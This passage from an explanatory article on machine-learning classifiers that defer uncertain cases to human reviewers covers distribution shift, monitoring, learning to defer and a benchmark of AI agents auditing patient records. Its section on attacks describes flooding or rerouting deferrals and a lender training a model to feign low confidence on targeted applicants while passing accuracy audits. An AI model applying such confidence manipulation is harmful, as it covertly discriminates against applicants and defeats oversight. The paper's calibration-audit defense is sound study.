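The learned score also used the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones, which probably helped it work on longer lists. The tests share questions, so the counts are only a rough guide. On two of the new subjects, one of which was sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so any threshold that met the target would have let few answers through. When the researchers deleted the right option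 from the list, making every possible answer wrong, their full method still answered about 60% of the questions with either model.

A method can also respond to change by abstaining on most cases. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of predicting a range for quantities such as the strength of concrete. Each range should contain the true value 95% of the time. Under severe changes, such as concrete older than any in the training data, the 11 methods that always gave a range captured the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. The twelfth stayed close to 95% on the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of them. On concrete, only 67% of its few answers contained the true value. Lawal and colleagues add that this method can't detect concept shift.

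This problem has occurred in breast-cancer screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the thresholds needed resetting. The right threshold can also depend on the equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each of three devices had its own threshold, but the share of cases that radiologists would have to discuss together was still at least double the current level.

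### Reviewers see only the deferred cases

Reviewers' verdicts also serve as labels, but only for the cases the classifier deferred. When the error on easy cases rises to 5% in the example, reviewers still find that the classifier would have been wrong on 20% of the deferred cases. Their verdicts don't reveal the 32 extra mistakes a day, because those are all among cases that nobody reviews.

This kind of feedback can also mislead a system that learns from it. Suppose a language model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, but its first three reviewed answers at that level happen to be right. A system that relies on this record will start answering at that level and never receive another label to correct it. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a lower confidence bound on accuracy. In a run of 50,000 questions, their formula gives a bound of about 1% after three right answers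 out of three. The bound reaches 75% only after 46 right answers in a row. But the method assumes that accuracy at each level never changes. Once the system has begun to answer at a level, it wouldn't detect a later decline.

A random audit of answered cases would detect the rise in the error rate. If reviewers check 40 of the 800 answers a day, they expect to find about four mistakes in ten days at the old error rate and 20 at the new one. They can use the binomial bound from the previous section to calculate a limit on the error rate from these counts. They have to sample from all answered cases, because checking only the answers with the lowest scores would miss a problem among the most confident ones.

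Audits also use up review capacity. If the 40 checks come out of the team's 200 reviews, the classifier has to answer 40 hard cases itself, which adds eight mistakes a day and doubles the total. Ten checks a day would add only two mistakes, but collecting the same evidence would take four times as long.

### Attacks on deferral

An attacker can submit cases designed to make the classifier abstain. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes this threat for attackers who tamper with training, and says it could either lower the system's performance or make it unavailable. The outcome depends on whether the operator fixes the threshold or the number of deferrals. Suppose an attacker adds 200 fake cases a day that score below every genuine one. With a fixed threshold, 400 cases go to a team that can review 200, and genuine hard cases wait. With deferrals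 fixed at 200, the fakes take up every review, so the classifier answers all 1,000 genuine cases and gets 48 wrong instead of eight.

Attackers can also change who reviews a case without changing the total number of deferrals. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) considers systems that choose among several experts. A slightly altered input can send a case to a less accurate expert, or to an associate of the attacker who is paid per case. The paper proposes training the routing system on altered inputs as a defense.

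Inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence can push the error rate above its limit. If 30 of the 800 easy-looking cases are manipulated to get a wrong answer, the error rate rises from 1% to almost 5%, while deferrals stay at 200. One defense is to abstain on anything that looks altered, but *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out that earlier studies assigned no penalty to such abstentions. It argues that rejecting a slightly altered input should carry a high penalty if the classifier could have answered it correctly. Otherwise, the defense makes it easier for an attacker to flood the reviewers, because a tiny alteration is enough to trigger a deferral.

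In theoretical work, the error limit can be zero. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the goal as making no mistakes on a sequence chosen by an adversary while bounding the number of abstentions. It cites an earlier result that, for some infinite classes of problems, allowing a limited number of mistakes gives a better bound on abstentions.

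People may also exaggerate their own cases. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models applicants who can pay to look better to a classifier but can't change whether they are qualified. In its worked example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, anyone above 0 is qualified, and the classifier abstains when the observed score is within $T$ of 0. Suppose exaggerating by more than one point isn't worth the cost.

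| Abstention band, $T$ | Unqualified applicants accepted, as a share of all applicants | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 25% |

With $T = 0.5$, applicants need a score of at least 0.5 to be accepted, which those with a true score below −0.5 cannot reach. Allowing abstention therefore halves the number of wrong acceptances even though the classifier never abstains, so even an operator with no reviewers would benefit. Widening the band to 1 adds two deferrals for each further mistake avoided. It also increases the number of qualified applicants who have to exaggerate, since anyone with a true score between 0 and 1 now must.

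The operator can be the dishonest party. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to give low confidence for those applicants, then cites this "uncertainty" to send them through a slow and demanding review. The training method lowers confidence in a chosen region of inputs but keeps the right answer slightly ahead, for instance at 55% against 45%. The model stays accurate, so an accuracy audit doesn't reveal the manipulation. The lender could meet both a 1% error cap and a 20% deferral cap while using its deferrals on the people it wants to discourage.

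The manipulation makes the model badly calibrated, because it reports 55% confidence on cases it nearly always gets right. To detect this, Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor measure calibration on a reference dataset. A cryptographic proof would show that the reported scores came from the deployed model without revealing the model. The reference dataset has to include enough people like those the lender is targeting.

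### What monitoring and fallback rules can restore

Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen. Certified thresholds can still be useful outside the laboratory, because an operator who keeps sampling current cases can replace an outdated guarantee with a new one.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic controller that labels a uniform random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the model's error over that period. The bound is valid at all time steps simultaneously, so checking it repeatedly doesn't weaken it. If the bound exceeds the error limit, the controller hands cases to people and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier model. The researchers tested the controller on tissue images from a series of hospitals, with a 20% error limit and labels that arrived 50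 steps late.

| Response to change | Safety violations | Recovery time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Abstain on uncertain cases only | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Controller without the error bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Controller with the error bound | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

All four methods detected the change after 19 to 24 steps, so the differences come from what they did next. The bound describes only recent cases, so a sudden change can still cause mistakes before enough labels arrive.

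Alarms that need no labels can help decide when to audit. Saeed and colleagues compared how often their models output each option in the latest 50 cases with the usual frequency. This test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class proportions that other detectors missed. But accuracy hadn't fallen when those changes occurred, so an alarm doesn't prove that the error rate has risen. The absence of an alarm also proves little, because the 5% error on easy cases might not trigger one.

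A stricter threshold is one possible fallback. Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on ordinary data and another on their two stand-in datasets. When they applied the stricter of the two to every case, the larger model exceeded the 10% limit in two of 27 tests instead of six, and coverage fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. They devised this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

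Any fallback that defers more cases needs people to review them. Lamaakal and colleagues assign a penalty of 0.3 units to handing cases to people, 1.5 to returning to an earlier model and 12 to retraining. These penalties make sense only if reviewers have time to spare. In the example, a full handoff would send 1,000 cases a day to a team that can review 200. That operator would need an earlier model that still works, or a way to turn cases away.

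## Whether to count the machine's errors or those of the whole human–machine system

Handing a case to a person rules out a machine error, but the person may get it wrong too. Selective error and joint error leave those mistakes out, and most of the insurer's calculations so far have assumed that its handlers never make any. System error, the error rate of all final decisions, counts both. If $H$ is the human error rate on deferred cases, system error is

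$$S = \phi R + (1-\phi)H.$$

Suppose a classifier answers 700 of 1,000 cases with 2% error, and people decide the other 300 with 10% error. The machine makes 14 mistakes and the people make 30, so system error is 4.4%. The operator then tightens the cap on selective error to 1%. The classifier now answers only 500 cases and makes five mistakes. People decide the other 500, and their error rate falls to 9% because the additional cases are easier. They still make 45 mistakes, so system error rises to 5.0%.

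The machine had made nine mistakes on the 200 cases now passed to people. If people are as accurate on these cases as they were on the original 300, they will make 15. The operator meets a stricter error limit and pays for 200 more reviews, but the whole system makes six more wrong decisions.

### Deferring where people do better

Let $r(x)$ again be the machine's conditional error, and let $h(x)$ be the probability that a person gets input $x$ wrong. Then

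$$S = E[r(X)] - E\big[(1-g(X))\,(r(X)-h(X))\big].$$

The first term is the error rate with no deferral. Each deferred case lowers the error by $r(x)-h(x)$, the human advantage on that case, or raises it if the machine would have done better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if reviews are free and unlimited, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that if the operator caps the deferral rate, the best rule is to defer the cases where the human advantage exceeds some threshold, which is never below zero.

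Suppose the insurer's handlers have the error rates below. Kind J claims lack important documents, so the handlers do no better than the classifier on them.

| Kind | Classifier's error | Handlers' error | Human advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2% | −2 |
| B | 1% | 2% | −1 |
| C | 2% | 3% | −1 |
| D | 5% | 3% | 2 |
| E | 7% | 3% | 4 |
| F | 9% | 3% | 6 |
| G | 11% | 3% | 8 |
| H | 21% | 8% | 13 |
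| I | 34% | 10% | 24 |
| J | 40% | 40% | 0 |

With 300 reviews a day, the insurer has been deferring kinds H, I and J, where the classifier is least sure. That leads to 93 wrong decisions. Deferring G, H and I instead leads to 85.

| Deferral rate | System error, least confident first | System error, largest human advantage first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
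| 30% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| 40% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| 70% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

At a 30% deferral rate, ranking by advantage leaves the classifier with kinds A to F and J. These are the same claims it answered in the earlier example, where the score mistakenly put kind J at the top, so its selective error is again 9.1% instead of 5%. A 5% cap on selective error would rule out this ranking, even though it gives the lowest system error possible with 300 reviews.

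The rule for prices also changes. With a mistake costing $100 and a review costing $15, the insurer earlier deferred kinds H, I and J. Once it accounts for the handlers' errors, a review is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 15 percentage points, so the insurer defers only kind I.

The machine's confidence alone still gives the right order for deferring cases if people's accuracy is the same on every case, or more generally if their advantage grows as the machine becomes less sure. It fails when the same cases are hard for both people and the machine.

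### The two constrained problems again

An operator who cares about system error can still cap either the workload or the error:

$$\min_g S \ \text{ subject to } \ 1-\phi \le b, \qquad\qquad \max_g \phi \ \text{ subject to } \ S \le \alpha.$$

Let $g_t$ be the rule that answers when the human advantage is below $t$. Repeating the earlier exchange argument with $r-h$ in place of $r$ shows that any other rule $g$ satisfies

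$$S(g) - S(g_t) \ge t\,[\phi(g)-\phi(g_t)].$$

For $t > 0$, the rule $g_t$ solves both problems. Any rule with at least as much coverage as $g_t$ has at least as much system error, and any rule with no more system error has no more coverage. The proof is simpler than the one for selective error because system error is an average over all cases, so there is no ratio to remove.

The equivalence ends once people are no more accurate than the classifier on the claims it would defer next. In the insurer's case, system error falls until the deferral rate reaches 60%, then stays flat and finally rises, so a handler team with time for 800 reviews should leave 200 of them unused. No deferral rate meets a 7% cap on system error, whereas a cap on joint error can always be met by deferring more. Sending every claim to people might look like the cautious choice, but it would break a 7.5% cap on system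 error.

These results assume that the workload limit is a maximum. Wu and colleagues instead give each worker a fixed share of the cases. The best rule still gives people the cases where their advantage is largest, but if their share is big enough, it includes some that the machine would handle better. A regulation that requires people to decide a minimum share of cases has the same effect.

### Learning to defer

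This way of setting up the problem comes from research on learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel began by charging each deferral with the loss that the human incurs. Mozannar and Sontag found a way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. They add one more output to an ordinary neural network, for "defer", and train it on past cases that record both the right answer $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. If $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to output $k$, the loss on each case is

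$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

The second term applies only when the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for each answer and the "defer" output become proportional, with the same constant, to the probability that the answer is correct and the probability that the expert is correct, respectively. Choosing the largest output then matches the best rule.

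A simpler approach is to train the classifier alone, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare it with the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The data contain two groups of cases, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Training it on all the data produces a compromise that probably suits neither group. Fitting it to the smaller group and leaving the larger one to the expert would work better.

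Okati and colleagues handle this by training in rounds. In each round, they set aside the training cases where the human's advantage over the current model is largest, up to the deferral budget, and retrain the model on the rest. New cases arrive without a right answer or a human decision, so a second model has to learn to predict which ones to defer. They also warn against estimating human error from the average of several experts' answers because, for squared error, the average understates the loss of a single expert by the variance among the experts' answers.

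All of these methods need expert decisions on past cases, which can be expensive. With several experts, the usual methods need every expert's answer on every training case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of those answers. Their budget limits how often experts are queried during training, but it doesn't limit how often the trained system defers to them.

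Human error also depends on how much effort people can put into each case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) studied photographs of the retina that doctors examine for diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and the time doctors saved on those was used to get additional opinions on the rest. An operator who uses automation to cut staff loses the benefit of those additional opinions.

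Raghu and colleagues also consider a planner who thinks a machine's mistake is worse than a doctor's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. The planner then minimizes

$$\lambda\,\phi R + (1-\phi)H,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on machine errors. With $\lambda = 1$ this is system error, and as $\lambda$ grows, human mistakes matter less and less. A small change can alter the decision. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.3, the insurer should go back to deferring kind J instead of kind G.

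### READY: the least review that meets a target

READY, a framework from Scale AI, solves the error-constrained problem for system error. Chatrath and colleagues tested it on 750 audits of patient records with 16 AI agent systems. In one audit, the agent has to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It finds the relevant blood tests, applies the clinical definition and chooses among "yes", "no" and two kinds of "indeterminate". It also states its confidence, and the policy sends every audit below a confidence threshold to a clinician.

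The researchers chose each threshold on half of the audits and tested it on the other half. On the first half, they looked for the policy that required the least review while its estimated accuracy beat the target by at least five percentage points. On the second half, they computed a 95% lower bound on the agent's accuracy on the accepted audits and combined it with an assumed accuracy for the clinicians. A policy qualified if the result met the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified, compared with 46% when they dropped the five-point margin.

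The two almost equally accurate agents in the opening section were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review than Sonnet 5 to qualify at the 76% target. The reported figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the audits it kept, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%.

Two other systems show how the threshold can limit an operator. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only policy that met the target on the first half sent every audit to a clinician. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% to clinicians and had an estimated accuracy of 76.2%, but the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5%. It would have failed even with perfect clinicians, because they reviewed too few audits to make up the difference.

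No clinicians took part in the experiment. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed audits right, whichever audits those were, and then repeated the analysis with other accuracy values. The table shows the share of audits that each system had to send for review at the 76% target. The last column averages over all 16 systems and 31 targets.

| Assumed clinician accuracy | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Average |
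|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is 27 points if clinicians are right 80% of the time and less than two points if they are always right. The comparison therefore depends on the clinicians' accuracy, which nobody measured. The definition of success also matters, since average review rose from 53.0% to 69.8% when the researchers also counted an audit as failed if the agent had made a serious procedural error.

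The 90% assumption also means that sending every audit to clinicians always gives the highest accuracy, because no system reached 90% accuracy on the audits it kept at any threshold. If clinicians did worse on the audits that confuse an agent, more review could lower accuracy, as in the example at the start of this section. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' accuracy may change with the threshold.

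### How people do on the cases they get

Some evidence suggests that people find the deferred cases harder. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues, the share of human annotators who agreed with the majority was almost nine percentage points lower where the language models had abstained than where they had judged. Agreement with a majority isn't the same as accuracy, and clinical audits are a different task. But a drop of that size would lower the figure for READY's clinicians from 90% to near that in the first row of the table.

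People may have information that the machine lacks, so they may be accurate even on cases where its confidence is low. A claims handler can phone the customer, and a doctor can examine the patient. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this in their model, and it is a good reason to measure human accuracy on deferred cases directly instead of guessing it from the machine's confidence.

Reviewers may also see the machine's answer before deciding, and Chatrath and colleagues describe overreliance on the machine as a central way in which human review fails. They cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That average is a reason not to assume gains like those for retinal photographs, though it doesn't rule them out for particular tasks.

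A simple model shows how much overreliance could matter. Suppose a handler adopts the classifier's verdict on a share $s$ of claims, whether or not it is right, and otherwise decides independently. The handler's error becomes $s\,r + (1-s)\,h$, so the human advantage shrinks to

$$(1-s)\,(r-h).$$

The best order for deferring claims stays the same, but each review prevents fewer mistakes. If handlers adopt half of the classifier's verdicts, the insurer's best 300 reviews prevent about 22 mistakes a day instead of 45. Even a review of kind I then saves only $12, so if reviews cost $15 each, the insurer should defer nothing. The insurer could keep the classifier's verdict from influencing handlers by hiding it until they have recorded their own. In the clinical audits, hiding the agent's report would also withhold evidence that could save the clinician time.

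### Reviewers who get tired

Human error can also rise during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists' recall, the share of relevant findings they caught, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings.

Suppose a handler's error rate rose at the same steady pace, by 0.12 percentage points with each review. Removing one review from a day of 50 would then prevent about 0.06 mistakes on the other claims, in addition to any effect on the removed claim itself. A review would therefore be worthwhile only if a fresh handler had an advantage of about six points over the classifier on that claim. With these numbers, kind F would be borderline, and deferring D or E would do more harm than good. If the decline is steady, only the number of reviews matters, but their timing during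 the day also matters if accuracy drops suddenly after a certain amount of work.

The paper's method, FALCON, is designed for such uneven declines. Its simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up, then get worse along an S-shaped curve. The deferral policy uses each image and the number of cases the reviewer has already handled, and learns by trial and error to maximize accuracy while keeping the total number of reviews within set limits. On a set of images in 100 categories, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over all coverage levels, was 0.8 points higher than that of the best of four older methods when reviewers barely tired, and 5.0 points higher when they tired quickly. Each method was tested on the same fatigue pattern it was trained on.

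The simulated reviewers' chance of error depends only on how much work they have done, so they are as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one. They also don't recover during a session. One test used the real mammogram curve, but applied it to simulated decisions about images of colon tissue. The results therefore show that a policy can exploit fatigue that follows a pattern like this, but not how large the gain would be with real people.

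### Errors that a reviewer can repair

A reviewer may recognize that an answer is wrong without being able to correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers from language models by

$$\frac{r\,c\,v}{q},$$

where $r$ is the estimated risk of an error, $c$ is how easily a reviewer could repair it, $v$ is its severity and $q$ is the cost of the review. This is closely related to human advantage. If a reviewer repairs a wrong answer with probability $c$ and never spoils a right one, the error after review is $r(1-c)$, and the advantage is exactly $rc$.

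They tested the ranking on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. With a budget of 144 reviews, or 20% of the answers, ranking by review value left 60.0% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by risk left 60.5%. This near-tie was almost unavoidable because 144 reviews had to leave at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed, and both rankings spent nearly every review on a wrong answer.

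The difference appeared when Park and colleagues counted repairs. Ranking by review value put about 102 repairable errors among the reviewed answers, compared with 43 for ranking by risk. After repairs, 71.6% of the wrong answers remained when ranked by review value and 88.1% when ranked by risk. The gain came mostly from altered numbers, which a reviewer could correct from the source. In the run that the paper breaks down by error type, ranking by review value sent no answers with exaggerated scope to review. When the researchers weighted unreviewed errors by severity, ranking by review value did worse than ranking by risk.

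This experiment had no human reviewers either. A fixed rule determined which errors were repairable, and the ranking probably benefited from using estimates of repairability for the same types of error. The measure also doesn't count the benefit of stopping a wrong answer that nobody can correct. Stopping such an answer would often be valuable to the insurer, because a handler who can't decide a kind J claim can ask for the missing documents before the insurer pays anything.

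### Measuring human error

An operator that wants to limit system error has to know how often its reviewers are wrong, which ordinary records don't show. The reviewer's verdict usually becomes the final decision, so an operator that treats final decisions as correct will measure a human error rate of zero. To estimate the real rate, it needs a second, independent verdict on a random sample of deferred cases, preferably from someone with more time or information.

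READY's lower bound covers only the agent's accuracy and takes the clinicians' accuracy as given, so it leaves out the uncertainty in estimating the latter. If a hospital checked 100 reviewed audits and found 90 of them right, it could say with 95% confidence only that its clinicians were right at least 84% of the time. The policies for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would still qualify, since they need clinicians to be right 67.7% and 80.5% of the time, respectively. The policy for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, would not, since it needs 89.0%.

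Ranking cases by human advantage takes still more data, because the operator also has to know how well people would do on cases the machine normally answers. The insurer could send handlers a random sample of those claims, but the handlers would then have time for fewer other reviews.

A cap on selective error avoids all of this, which is a good reason for a software supplier to prefer it. The supplier can test its own product but cannot control a hospital's clinicians, their workload or whether they look at the software's answer first. System error is the better measure for the hospital because it is responsible for the final decisions.

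A hospital or insurer that keeps a selective-error cap can check whether tightening it would help by having people and the machine decide the same kinds of cases near the threshold. In the example at the start of this section, the machine was wrong on 4.5% of the 200 reassigned cases and people were wrong on 7.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital or insurer would need each to decide about 770 cases.
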